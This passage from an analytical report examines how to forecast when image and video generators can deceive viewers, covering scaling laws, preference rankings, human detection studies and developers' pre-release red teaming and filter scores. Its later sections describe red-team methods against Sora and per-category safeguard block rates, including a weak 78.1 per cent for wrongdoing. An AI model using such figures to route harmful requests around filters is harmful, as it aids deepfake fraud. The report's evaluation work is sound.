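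A flat curve also makes dates harder to forecast than losses. In the driving study, the reducible loss was 12 per cent higher than predicted, which corresponded to a factor of two in compute. With an exponent of 0.1, the same error would correspond to a factor of three. A fairly small error in the fit can therefore shift the forecast date for reaching a particular loss by many months.

### From loss to what viewers see

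The best evidence that lower loss means better pictures comes from *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper. It compares the losses of image models of several sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, with people's preferences and with two automatic tests of whether a picture matches its prompt. Models with lower loss did better on all three measures. In a smaller experiment with video, people also preferred the output of models with lower loss.

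This correlation is among models that share a recipe, and it concerns overall preference. In the paper's main comparison with rival generators, people judged which picture was more attractive, which followed the prompt better and which spelled its text correctly. A forger has different needs, such as a face that the victim's relatives would recognise.

An average can also improve while one ability gets worse. On GenEval, one of the automatic tests, the overall score rose from 0.58 for the smallest of four models to 0.68 for the largest, but the score for drawing objects in the right colours fell from 0.78 to 0.74. Anyone forecasting the colour score from the overall trend would have predicted a rise.

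Chickering and colleagues fitted power laws to four automatic measures of picture quality. All four improved predictably with compute once the researchers had tuned, for each model, how strongly the prompt guides the picture. But the best way to divide compute between data and model size depended on the measure. Using more data was better according to FID and KID, which compare generated pictures statistically with real ones. Larger models did better on CMMD and on CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. A developer can therefore choose a model that is best by one measure and not by another. Chickering and colleagues left open how these measures relate to human preference, and *Pixel-Space Post-Training of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) warns that FID in particular tracks it poorly.

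In the driving study, the loss fell by less than 6 per cent between the models with 1.1 billion and 9 billion parameters. Three of four measures of video quality improved, but the fourth worsened from 33.9 to 37.2 (lower is better). The sample videos suggest a much larger difference between the models than the loss does. In a difficult five-second scene, the smaller model's video broke down after about 2.5 seconds, while the larger model's stayed coherent to the end. The threshold model would predict this, but one scene is weak evidence.

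Faces, hands and lips are harder still to forecast because they take up so little of the frame. If a speaker's mouth accounts for 1 per cent of a video model's loss, halving the error there would make the lips far more accurate but lower the total loss by only 0.5 per cent, about a seventh of the error in the driving forecast. The total loss could therefore follow its predicted curve closely while the lips improved much faster or slower than expected. Henighan and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary, as the loss on individual pictures fell with model size in the same way as the average, but a whole picture is a much coarser unit than a mouth.

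The driving study cannot help with this question because the company that supplied the footage had blurred every face. Lip movement is a further problem because whether it looks right depends on the sound, and the video formulas above measure only the loss on the picture.

A law fitted directly to human judgments would avoid some of these difficulties. *Several questions of visual generation in 2024* (2024) proposed one, with the share of people who prefer a model's pictures in place of the loss. The field of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, suggests a possible form. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward did not improve smoothly with compute, but that an Elo rating did:

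R(C) = R₀ + k · log₁₀ C

The relation allowed reliable forecasts up to 100 times beyond the compute used in the fit. If a video generator followed it and gained 100 points with each tenfold increase in compute, viewers would prefer the larger model's clips 64 per cent of the time.

A rating of this kind would still measure appeal. To forecast deception, a laboratory could show people clips from each model in its small family, record how often they accept a clip as real, and relate that share to the loss. Errors in forecasting the loss would then carry over into the forecast of deception. Suppose the odds of acceptance double whenever the reducible loss falls by 10 per cent, and a laboratory expects its next model to deceive half of all viewers. If the reducible loss turned out 12 per cent higher than forecast, as in the driving study, the model would deceive only 32 per cent. An equal error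 in the other direction would mean about 68 per cent, and the laboratory would have prepared for too little deception.

### What shifts the curve

A new model design can reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given loss. Ge and colleagues trained their own model and one with the design of Wan 2.1, an open video model, on the same data. The Wan design needed 4.29 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a loss of 0.149, and theirs needed 6.27 × 10¹⁹, about seven times less. If a developer's compute were growing fourfold a year, switching from the Wan design to theirs would let it reach the same loss about 17 months earlier.

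Part of that gain came from the last change Ge and colleagues made, a better rule for carrying the learning rate and other settings over from a small model to a large one. The rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.4, though an outsider would hardly think of it as a new design.

Chickering and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the slope of a scaling law depends more on the data than on the model's design, and Ge and colleagues cite a similar finding that new designs mostly shift the curve. If so, a forecaster can keep the old slope and needs only one or two results from the new design to reposition the curve, though those results usually belong to the developer.

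The same loss can also mean different things in different models. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 let the network that compresses pictures keep more detail, which made the compressed pictures harder to predict but improved the final ones. Chickering and colleagues could not directly compare losses between resolutions. A forecaster would therefore learn little from the loss of a rival's model without knowing how the rival measured it.

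Better captions improve results at the same compute. The Stable Diffusion 3 team trained two identical models for the same number of steps, one with the original captions and one with half of them replaced by detailed machine-written ones. The GenEval score rose from 43.3 to 49.8 per cent, and success at placing objects in the right position rose from 6.5 to 18 per cent. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the team's model with 8 billion parameters scored 6 points higher on GenEval than its model with 2 billion. The set-ups differed, but better captions seem to have raised the score by about as much as a fourfold increase in size.

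Post-training, the further training after the main run, adds gains that a curve fitted to the main run leaves out. Tuning on people's preferences raised the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model from 0.68 to 0.71 on GenEval. *Pixel-Space Post-Training of Latent Diffusion Models* changed only this stage, by also scoring the model on the finished pixels, and obtained better results in human comparisons of visual flaws and appeal. In the driving study, a post-trained 1.1-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 9-billion-parameter model on three of four quality measures. Post-training also taught the smaller model to follow a specified route, so the comparison is not purely one of picture quality.

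Tencent's scaling laws covered only the first stage of training, which used short, low-resolution clips. The team then moved to longer clips and higher resolutions, and finally tuned the model on about a million clips that people had selected for their beauty and movement. These later stages do much to make a clip look professional, but a forecaster could have learned little about their effect from the fitted curve.

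Some abilities appear under conditions that the loss does not measure. Ge and colleagues trained their model on five-second clips and then used it to generate 30-second videos. By one measure of picture quality, the last five seconds were only 6.5 per cent worse than a normal five-second clip. The drop for Wan 2.1 was 50.5 per cent, although the test used a resolution and frame rate for which Wan was not designed. A forecaster could not have predicted from the loss on five-second clips which of the two models would handle longer videos well.

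### What a laboratory knows and an outsider has to estimate

A developer knows its compute budget, data and model design, and can fit the curve to its own small models. It can also check the forecast while the large model is still training. Chickering and colleagues found that the training curves of their three smallest models, once rescaled, matched each other to within random variation after the first 15 per cent of training. If the same holds for larger models, a developer can see early in training whether the model is following the forecast. It can also generate clips from the unfinished model and test them on people months before release.

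An outsider must first estimate the training compute, which is possible when a developer publishes enough detail. Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a video model with 30 billion parameters, trained on up to 6,144 high-end chips, and lists the number of samples in each stage. The stage that used the most compute had 73.8 million samples of up to about 73,000 tokens each. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives roughly 10²⁴ operations for that stage. The true figure could be lower because some clips were shorter, or higher because the rule leaves out the computation needed to relate every part of a long clip to every other part.

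That is about 700 times the compute of the 9-billion-parameter driving model. An outsider who applied the driving formula to a model as large as *Movie Gen* would be extrapolating much further than Besnier and colleagues did, and to a model with different footage and a different design.

Many developers publish less. OpenAI showed samples from Sora at several multiples of a base amount of compute but did not disclose the base. If a developer reveals only the number of parameters, estimates of compute vary widely depending on which published law is used. For a model ten times as large as its predecessor, Tencent's video exponent implies about 580 times the compute and Adobe's about 60 times. The developer also may not have chosen the best size for its compute. Chickering and colleagues found that doubling the data per parameter at the same total compute raised the loss by less than 0.5 per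 cent. A developer can therefore make a model about 30 per cent smaller, and cheaper to run, with almost no increase in loss.

The amount of available footage does not reliably limit a video model's capability. Besnier and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters on 55 hours of driving video instead of 5,500, repeating each clip about 200 times. The loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. Larger models will probably need more varied footage, but an outsider should hesitate to assume that a small archive rules out a capable specialised generator.

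With the driving study's exponent, a threefold error in an outsider's estimate of compute changes the forecast of the reducible loss by less than 20 per cent. Uncertainty about the recipe is likely to matter more, since a better design alone made a sevenfold difference in Adobe's comparison. An outsider can therefore forecast a range of dates, with the earliest assuming that a developer has found a similar improvement and kept it private.

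The laboratory also benefits from the timing of disclosure. Meta published the figures for *Movie Gen* when the model was finished, so outsiders could use them only to forecast later models. Meta's staff could have forecast the loss of *Movie Gen* before its training began.

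## Benchmarks, preference rankings and tests on viewers

A scaling law predicts a generator's loss, but to find out what the generator can do, researchers have to measure the pictures and clips it makes. They can score them with a program, let the public vote between rival generators, or ask people to tell generated media from real. Any of these can show that a jump has happened, but a forecaster needs a measure that changes before the jump, or one that someone can take before the model is released.

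### Automated scores

The best-known automated score for images is the Fréchet distance. A program passes thousands of real pictures and thousands of generated ones through a recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. For each collection, the program works out the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how the numbers vary together. It then calculates:

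d² = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here r marks the real collection, 9 marks the generated one, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the network gave only one number per picture, the formula would reduce to (μᵣ − μ₉)² + (σᵣ − σ₉)², where μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. If the numbers for real pictures had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those for generated pictures had 0.5 and 0.8, the result would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The video version uses a network trained on video clips, so unnatural movement affects the result as well as appearance.

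Because the distance describes a whole collection, it can miss a generator's ability to make the one good picture a forger needs. A generator that made flawless portraits, but only of young women, would score badly because its output varies too little. A small distance doesn't prove that pictures are realistic, either. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) selected 70,000 generated and 60,000 real pictures that were unusually close together by this measure. When given one of each, a detector trained on other pictures from the same project still gave the generated one the higher detection score about 87 per cent of the time.

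VBench, a widely used set of video tests, splits quality into parts. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose quality score has six parts: subject steadiness, background steadiness, smoothness of motion, amount of motion, the beauty of single frames, and their technical quality. A clip in which almost nothing happens can do well on steadiness because little changes.

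Liang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out generated clips and compared its answers with these scores. Gemini missed more of the clips with a steady subject and background. The beauty of the frames made no clear difference. More movement raised the VBench score but made clips easier for Gemini to detect. A generator could therefore score higher on the benchmark while its clips became easier to recognise as generated.

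Automated scores can also saturate, so that generated clips score about as well as real ones. For *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) used eight open models to make more than 20,000 clips of people, inspected every clip and regenerated the bad ones. A program that looks for 68 points on a face located all of them clearly in 89 per cent of frames from the final clips, compared with 89 and 93 per cent for two sets of real recordings. On an automatic score for face quality, the generated clips averaged 0.47 and the two real sets averaged 0.44 and 0.60.

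The generators scored almost as well as real footage on these measures, but viewers could still see a difference. In paired comparisons, 118 raters judged the generated clip more realistic than the real one only 24 per cent of the time. The test used only ten pairs, though the gap is wide. Once a score reaches the level of real footage, it cannot measure further progress, which may matter most for deception.

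Scores on tests of physical plausibility have more room to improve. Physics-IQ has a generator continue a recorded scene and compares the result with what really happened. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), a revised version of the test, recounts the original finding that Sora, Runway, Pika and three other early systems had a severely limited understanding of physics, and that how real a clip looked was largely independent of its physical accuracy. A low score therefore did not rule out convincing deepfakes, particularly of a person talking to a camera, which gives a generator fewer chances to get physics wrong than a collapsing bridge does.

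A rising physics score may be the closest thing to an automated early warning for generated footage of disasters and battles. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes newer models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, as markedly better than those in the original test. *K2V* (2026), which presents a method for making generated motion more plausible, acknowledges that such work could make detection harder. However, forecasters cannot use these scores to predict when a dangerous jump will occur without also testing how viewers respond as the physics improves.

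Physics-IQ results may become a weaker warning as the test is used more. Developers now report them when they launch models, and some methods optimise for the test directly, so a model may improve more on the test's scenes than on others. New tests such as *PVBench* (2026), which measures individual objects, avoid this problem for a while, but each starts a new series of results, and forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend from a single point.

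As with the loss, only the developer can take these measurements on an unfinished model.

### Preference rankings

In a preference ranking, voters choose between two clips made from the same prompt without knowing which model made which. If one model's Elo rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them. A 200-point lead wins about 76 per cent, and a 400-point lead about 91 per cent. Unlike most benchmarks, the scale has no ceiling, so a better model can always score higher than the last.

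The table gives the best text-to-video score on several dates, from two rankings that use different scales.

| Date | Ranking | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | Artificial Analysis | Runway Gen-4.5 | 1,247 |
| 27 January 2026 | Arena | Google and OpenAI, level | 1,370 |
| 6 March 2026 | Arena | Google | 1,381 |
| 12 May 2026 | Arena | ByteDance | 1,457 |
| About May 2026 | Artificial Analysis, silent video | HappyHorse-1.0 (Alibaba) | 1,357 |
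| 1 December 2026 | Arena | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 1,541 |

The Arena scores are reasonably comparable over time. OpenAI's best model, for instance, scored 1,370 in January and 1,368 in both May and December. Voters would be expected to choose December's leader over January's about 73 per cent of the time.

By March, the best score had risen by 11 points since January, or about 9 points a month. At that rate it would have reached 1,457 in late November, but ByteDance reached it by May, a jump of about six months by the AI Impacts formula. A forecaster in March could not have trusted the earlier rate, though, because the margins of error on the January and March scores were 14 and 16 points. If the true rise had been 30 points, the jump would shrink to about a month.

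A forecast based on the spring figures would have erred in the other direction, by being too high. Between March and May the best score rose by about 35 points a month, which implied nearly 1,690 by the start of December. The old rate implied about 1,460. The actual score was 1,541, about a third of the way from the lower forecast to the higher.

Rankings can give a little notice of a launch. Runway (2025) announced Gen-4.5 on 1 December with a score dated 30 November, so voters had already been judging its clips. An observer who saw an unfamiliar model rise in the rankings would have known something better was coming. This notice helps a journalist more than a bank, because it comes when the model is already finished.

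The two rankings sometimes put different models in the lead. When xAI launched Grok Imagine 1.0 in early 2026, the model ranked first on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video list, ahead of Gen-4.5, but fourth on Arena, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. A forecast about "the best video model" therefore has to specify which ranking will determine the outcome.

Neither ranking measures how far a generator is from real footage. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model would leave every predicted vote unchanged. Veo 3.1 scores 1,364 on Arena and scored 1,094 on Artificial Analysis's list for video with sound, which has a different zero point and different competitors. A 100-point lead could separate two generators whose videos fool no viewers, or two that fool every viewer and differ only in style.

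Rankings also depend on what voters are asked. *Image Generators in the Arena* explains that in Artificial Analysis' ranking of image generators, people choose the picture that better reflects the prompt. A glossy, well-composed picture can win that vote even if it looks artificial.

One remedy would be to enter real clips as an unnamed competitor, which would give generators' scores a fixed reference point. In the comparison by Leotta and colleagues, raters favoured generated clips in 24 per cent of judgments, which would put real footage about 200 points ahead, or less if some raters called the two equal. A shrinking gap would be a warning that anyone could understand, at least for the kind of scene tested.

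### How to read a test on viewers

A test on viewers measures deception more directly. It gives a hit rate, which is the share of generated clips that people call generated, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of real clips that they call generated. A viewer who can't tell the difference and is only guessing has the same rate for both. For example, someone who calls every clip generated has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%.

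In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people five-second silent clips of a single person speaking. Viewers called 52.6 per cent of the generated clips fake, compared with 24 per cent of the real ones. Guessing "fake" 24 per cent of the time would have caught only 24 per cent of the generated clips, so the viewers did 29 percentage points better than guessing, though they were far from reliable. The researchers call the 52.6 per cent detection rate barely above chance, but that description doesn't account for how rarely viewers called real clips fake.

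The table compares four studies on this basis. Its last column is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which would be zero for viewers who were guessing.

| Study | Viewers | Clips | Hit rate | False alarms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 volunteers | Films, history and nature | 57% | 36% | 21 points |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 US adults | Everyday scenes | 62% | 37% | 25 points |
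| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 students | A person speaking | 53% | 24% | 29 points |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 reviewers | Wars, disasters and other crises | 60% | 23% | 38 points |

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed each volunteer 18 real and 18 generated clips, each 8 to 12 seconds long. They concluded that viewers were biased towards judging clips synthetic. However, the volunteers answered "AI" for only about 47 per cent of the clips, when half were AI, which suggests a slight bias the other way. The exception was nature footage, where viewers took about half of the real clips for generated video.

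In the same study, people caught 79 per cent of clips animated from a still image but only 43 per cent of those made from text. That comparison is hard to use because the clips for each technique came from a different generator, which supplied only six. The clips made from text came from Google's Veo 3, which may simply have been the better model.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited a much larger sample, with quotas for age, gender and race. Each person judged 18 silent clips, and the generated ones were made by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Average accuracy was 62.5 per cent, but the best quarter of viewers were right 82 per cent of the time and the worst quarter 45 per cent. The worst quarter had expected to get 59 per cent right. A fraudster who contacts thousands of people can profit from the worst quarter even if the average viewer does well.

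None of these four studies tests cloned voices, which are enough for telephone fraud. Sarfraz and colleagues cite work by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time. A bank that relied on the video results would underestimate its exposure to telephone fraud.

### Whether the results form a trend

If viewers had become steadily worse at spotting each new generation, a forecaster could extend the line. The clearest test of this uses still pictures. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, assigned each of 524 participants to one of five generators and asked them to judge single faces as real or fake. These are the results before any training, averaged over the study's two groups:

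| Generator | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% |
| GPT-5's image generator | 2025 | 78% |

Fake faces became easier to identify across the first four points. A straight line through those points predicts that people would identify GPT-5's faces correctly 91 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 78 per cent. A forecaster who relied on the line would have told a social media platform that fake faces were becoming less of a problem.

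The likely reason is that the generators were built for different purposes. The StyleGAN models mainly make faces, and their developers trained them on the same photo collection that supplied the study's real faces. Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 can make images of almost anything, and both tended to give faces an overly perfect look that untrained viewers noticed. The prompts may have contributed to this look, and a forger could try to avoid it by rewording them.

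Training can also change viewers' accuracy. One group had a short lesson on the typical faults of GPT-5's pictures, and its accuracy on single images rose from 82 to 94 per cent. A more general lesson left the other group's accuracy on GPT-5 almost unchanged and lowered its accuracy on Stable Diffusion by about 7 points. Across the whole study, people who returned five months later showed no significant decline. Forecasters therefore have to allow for the effect on accuracy of both the generator and what viewers have learned to look for.

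The videos in *DF26* show no clear trend either. The next table lists the generators by release date, with their August 2026 scores on Artificial Analysis. For the last column, the generator started from the first frame of a real recording.

| Generator | Released | Elo | Hit rate, from text | Hit rate, from a real frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | July 2025 | 1,106 | 52% | 34% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | November 2025 | 1,016 | 43% | 46% |
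| Wan 2.6 | December 2025 | 1,185 | 75% | Not tested |
| Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 1,213 | 47% | Not tested |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | January 2026 | 1,221 | 77% | Not tested |
| Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 1,212 | 58% | Not tested |
| LTX 2.3 | March 2026 | 1,120 | 45% | 25% |

Grok Imagine had the highest preference score but was the easiest to spot, while HunyuanVideo had the lowest score and was the hardest to spot among clips made from text. Alibaba's Wan 2.6 scored 79 Elo points higher than its Wan 2.2, yet viewers spotted 75 per cent of its text-made clips, compared with 52 per cent for the older model. Small differences mean little, because each figure rests on only about 100 to 130 answers and the commercial models did not make clips of official statements. The large differences are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a better-liked model is always more deceptive.

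The 25 per cent detection rate for LTX 2.3 is the most worrying result in the study. The false alarm rate was 24 per cent, so viewers did no better than guessing. LTX 2.3 has open weights, and an impersonator with a photograph of the victim would also start from a real frame. The model was not at the top of the Elo ranking, so anyone who tracked only the leaders would have missed it.

A test with crisis footage gave a more orderly result. Liang and colleagues generated every clip from a frame of a real event. Their reviewers identified 69 per cent of the clips from open models as generated, but only 53 per cent of those from closed models. The rate was 41 per cent for Seedance 2.0, which also ranks highest on Arena among the models they named by version. All 20 reviewers found the open models' clips easier to identify.

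The two results are compatible if a model's visible weaknesses depend on the scene. Several open models can convincingly generate someone sitting and talking, but floods and explosions are much harder, so the stronger models still have an advantage there. The threshold model described earlier would then apply separately to each type of scene. Each type would have its own crossing date, so "video that fools people" is too broad a target for a forecast.

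The best evidence of a decline in detection over time is a comparison in *DF26*. The same viewers also judged clips from two older datasets, mostly face swaps, animated portraits and altered lips. They caught 75 and 70 per cent of those fakes, compared with 53 per cent of the newer, fully generated clips, with similar false alarm rates across all three sets. But the older and newer clips also differ in the type of forgery. Some of the face-swap tools fooled viewers more often than most of the new generators did. Viewers caught only 42 per cent of the swaps made with HifiFace and 43 per cent of those made with InSwapper.

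Results from different studies form an even less reliable series. Shykula and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers that put human performance near chance, yet the later studies in the table above found accuracy of 60 to 66 per cent. Generators did not get worse in the meantime, but the studies used different clips, viewers and questions, and those differences affected accuracy more than two years of technical progress did.

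### What short, silent and forewarned tests leave out

Most of these studies used clips 5 to 12 seconds long. If a generator has a 10 per cent chance of making a visible mistake in each second, a 5-second clip has a 41 per cent chance of containing a mistake and a 30-second clip has a 96 per cent chance. Results on short clips are therefore weak evidence about long ones. They are still relevant to social media, where a few seconds may be enough to spread a false story.

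Three of the four video studies in the table removed the sound. This probably made some fakes harder to catch, because viewers could not notice a flat voice or lips that lagged behind the words. But viewers also could not hear a familiar voice, which might have persuaded them that a fake was real. Including sound could therefore raise or lower the hit rate, and its absence is a serious gap because generators can produce speech and picture together.

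Forewarning raises detection rates more predictably. Participants knew they were judging whether clips were real, and Xue and colleagues point out that everyday scenes may not prompt people to ask that question. If only one viewer in five asked it, and those who did caught 53 per cent of fakes, the overall hit rate would be about 11 per cent. Laboratory figures are better treated as a measure of how well alert viewers detect fakes than as a forecast of how many people a forgery will deceive.

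The share of fakes in a test also differs from the share in ordinary life. Suppose one clip in 100 is generated and viewers perform as they did in *DF26*. Among 10,000 clips, they would flag 53 of the 100 fakes and about 2,400 real recordings. People who behaved like this outside a test would soon learn to ignore their suspicions, or would come to doubt everything. Reviewers in the crisis study judged 23 per cent of the real clips to be generated, and such errors help anyone who wants to dismiss genuine footage.

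Averages also understate what a patient forger can do. In a set of about 16,000 generated clips, Liang and colleagues found 633 that were labelled real by all five people who judged them. Half of these came from Kling and Seedance 2.0, and they made up roughly one in ten of each model's clips. By the earlier formula for retries, 20 attempts with either model would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one such clip, compared with about 28 per cent for the open models, where the share was 1.6 per cent. The share of clips that fool every judge is a better figure to track than the average hit rate because it is closer to what a forger can use.

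Publication takes time, too. Xue and colleagues collected their answers in November 2025 and published them a year later. By then, Arena's ratings implied that voters would prefer the leading model to Sora 2 Pro, OpenAI's strongest entry, about 73 per cent of the time. The crisis study appeared in August 2026, five months after the release of Seedance 2.0. Platforms could have taken its result as a warning about the open models that would follow, but MiniMax H3, an open model that Arena's voters rate almost as highly as Seedance 2.0, had been available to download since July.

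Such a test need not take that long. About 400 independent judgments are enough to estimate a hit rate to within 5 percentage points, and half of Xue's participants finished 18 clips in 13 minutes or less. A standing panel could show the same real footage to similar viewers whenever a major closed model appeared, and publish the results within weeks. The results would still come too late to warn anyone about that model, which only its developer can test before release, but they could give platforms and banks a few months' notice before a comparable model became free to download.

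## Evaluations inside laboratories before release

A developer's own tests could give the earliest warning of a capability jump, because they come before release. Developers publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards (Google calls its versions model cards). The cards contain more numbers than they did in 2022, but most measure how often safeguards stop forbidden requests, and few measure how well the model could deceive people.

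### Who tries the model first

Developers usually widen access to a model in stages. Their own staff try it first, followed by red teamers, who try to make it produce harmful output so that developers can correct its weaknesses. A limited group of users then tries it before the public does.

OpenAI took its image generator DALL·E 2 through these stages slowly. It invited 23 outside researchers to red team the model in February 2022, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and began a limited preview in April. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May, and that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 more people a week. At that pace, admitting a million people would have taken 19 years, but in July OpenAI began inviting that many from its waiting list.

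The campaign group Ekō reports in *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* that Sora 2 reached a million downloads in five days, although it was available only by invitation in the United States and Canada. A developer can discover a problem during a slow launch while it affects few people, but has to find it in tests before release when a launch is as fast as Sora 2's.

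According to OpenAI, red teamers tried a version of the original Sora without the product's safeguards in early 2024. More than 300 users in over 60 countries made over 500,000 requests in nine months, and red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December. The system card does not include the results from the unprotected version, which would have been the most useful to a forecaster because they came most of a year before the public release.

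Even 15,000 test generations are few compared with public use. In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Sora 2's developers, product lead Rohan Sahai says the model produces almost seven million generations a day, which is about 15,000 every three minutes. If a failure occurred at random once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 15,000 would miss it 86 per cent of the time, while the public would encounter it about 70 times a day. Skilled red teamers do better than random testing because they look for weak points, but they cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will try.

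### From red teaming to a score

Sora's red teamers covered sexual content, violence, self-harm, illegal activity and misinformation. They tried plain and disguised requests, uploaded pictures, and used the editing tools separately and together. OpenAI learned from their work that it needed stronger filters for uploads, particularly those showing people, and made changes before release. Red teaming is good at finding types of failure that the developer did not consider, but it does not show how common those failures are, so developers also run automated tests.

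OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes such a test:

1. Staff collected thousands of hostile prompts from red teaming and sorted them by the policy that each was meant to break.
2. A "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, generated clips from the prompts.
3. OpenAI graded the clips and turned the results into an automated test.
4. The product's filters examined the frames, captions and audio transcripts. OpenAI then calculated how much unsafe content they blocked and how much harmless content they allowed.

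The grader can be an AI model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a card from April 2026, defines an unsafe image by the consensus of ten judgments from an automated grader. It reports the share of unsafe images that either the prompt filter or the image filter caught. For example, if the image filter catches 90 of 100 unsafe images and the prompt filter catches five of the remaining ten, the combined rate is 95 per cent.

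An image that the grader wrongly labels safe never enters the 100, so it does not count as a miss. This is a particular problem for deepfakes, because a grader may recognise a president but cannot identify an unfamiliar face as the user's neighbour. The harm can also depend on how the image is used after it leaves the service. OpenAI gives the example of a generated protest, which is legitimate in a film but becomes disinformation when someone presents it as news.

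Developers may also improve a model's test results without making it safer in general. Google's *Veo*, a technical report on the video generator Veo 3, describes a partial remedy. A group outside the development team runs "assurance" tests, keeps the test data from the developers and gives them only the main findings. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a mixture of large-scale evaluations and red teaming across the company's products.

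### What the published figures measure

OpenAI's system cards have had roughly the same parts for several years. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) covered red teaming, evaluations of important risks, and safeguards, as the two Sora cards do. Google publishes less about its results. The May 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the types of safety test but gives no scores. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, is much more detailed.

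| Model | Date | Who tested it before wide release | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | April–May 2022 | 23 outside red teamers, then preview users | Possible violations in under 0.05% of downloaded or shared images; reviewers confirmed about 30% of those |
| Sora | December 2024 | Red teamers in nine countries and over 300 early users | Filters stopped 97.6% of nudity tests and 98.2% of deceptive election prompts |
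| Veo 3 | 2025 | Google's development, assurance and red teams | Written findings on deepfakes, cybersecurity and weapons, without scores |
| Sora 2 | September 2025 | OpenAI's outside red-team network | Filters stopped 95.1–99.7% of unsafe content and allowed 94.6–99.1% of harmless content |
| Gemini Omni Flash | May 2026 | Google's specialist red teams and automated tests | No scores |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Automated tests with hostile prompts | 1.09% of hostile prompts produced an unsafe image that reached the user |

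The DALL·E 2 figures come from monitoring real users, so they depend on what those users wanted to make. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, the percentages would imply no more than about 450 confirmed violations. But OpenAI had chosen users it trusted and, as Jang explains, had asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces. The low count therefore gave outsiders almost no evidence of how the model would behave when used by someone who wanted to make a deepfake.

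Later figures come from adversarial prompts, which test safeguards better. Some samples are small. Sora's nudity result rests on about 200 tests, and the filters missed about five, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94 to 99 per cent. The election result uses about 500 synthetic prompts from OpenAI, and roughly one in nine of the prompts the filter flagged was harmless.

The 1.09 per cent in the newest card can't be compared directly with the miss rates for Sora 2's filters, which reached 4.9 per cent in some categories, because the figures have different denominators. For Images 2.5, OpenAI counted every hostile prompt, including the 77 per cent that led to a safe image. Safeguards blocked another 21.9 per cent. Counting only the blocked prompts and the unsafe images that got through, the safeguards stopped 95.3 per cent. The next table applies the same calculation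 to each category, using the better of the two Images 2.5 models.

| Category | Sora | Sora 2 | Images 2.5, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content | 97.6% | 96.0%, or 98.4% with a person's likeness | 99.4% |
| Election or political content | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Violence and gore | No figure | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm | No figure | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Hate | No figure | 96.8%, including extremism | 97.1% |
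| Other wrongdoing | No figure | No figure | 78.1% |

The recalculated figures are rough and probably generous, because some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures. The test prompts also changed between cards, so the rows do not show whether safeguards improved. The low figure for wrongdoing, a category that probably includes fraud, is easy to overlook in the original card because it appears there as a failure rate of 2.86 per cent.

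A perfect score can also be weak evidence of safety when the test is small. Images 2.5 produced no unsafe images in the extremism test, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 7 per cent would pass all 39 about one time in 17. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the failure rates of Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 in any category, although the overall rate fell from 1.64 to 1.09 per cent.

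A small failure rate can let through many harmful clips. Suppose one in 1,000 of Sora 2's seven million daily generations had come from a request for forbidden sexual content, and the filters had missed 4 per cent of those requests. About 280 clips a day would have got through. Stricter filters would have reduced that number but blocked more legitimate work. If the filters had blocked 3.8 per cent of all other requests, as they did with harmless content in the same test category, they would have stopped about 266,000 harmless clips a day. Ordinary requests probably trigger filters less often than test prompts do, but the example shows why a developer cannot block everything doubtful.

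### Safeguard scores and dangerous capability

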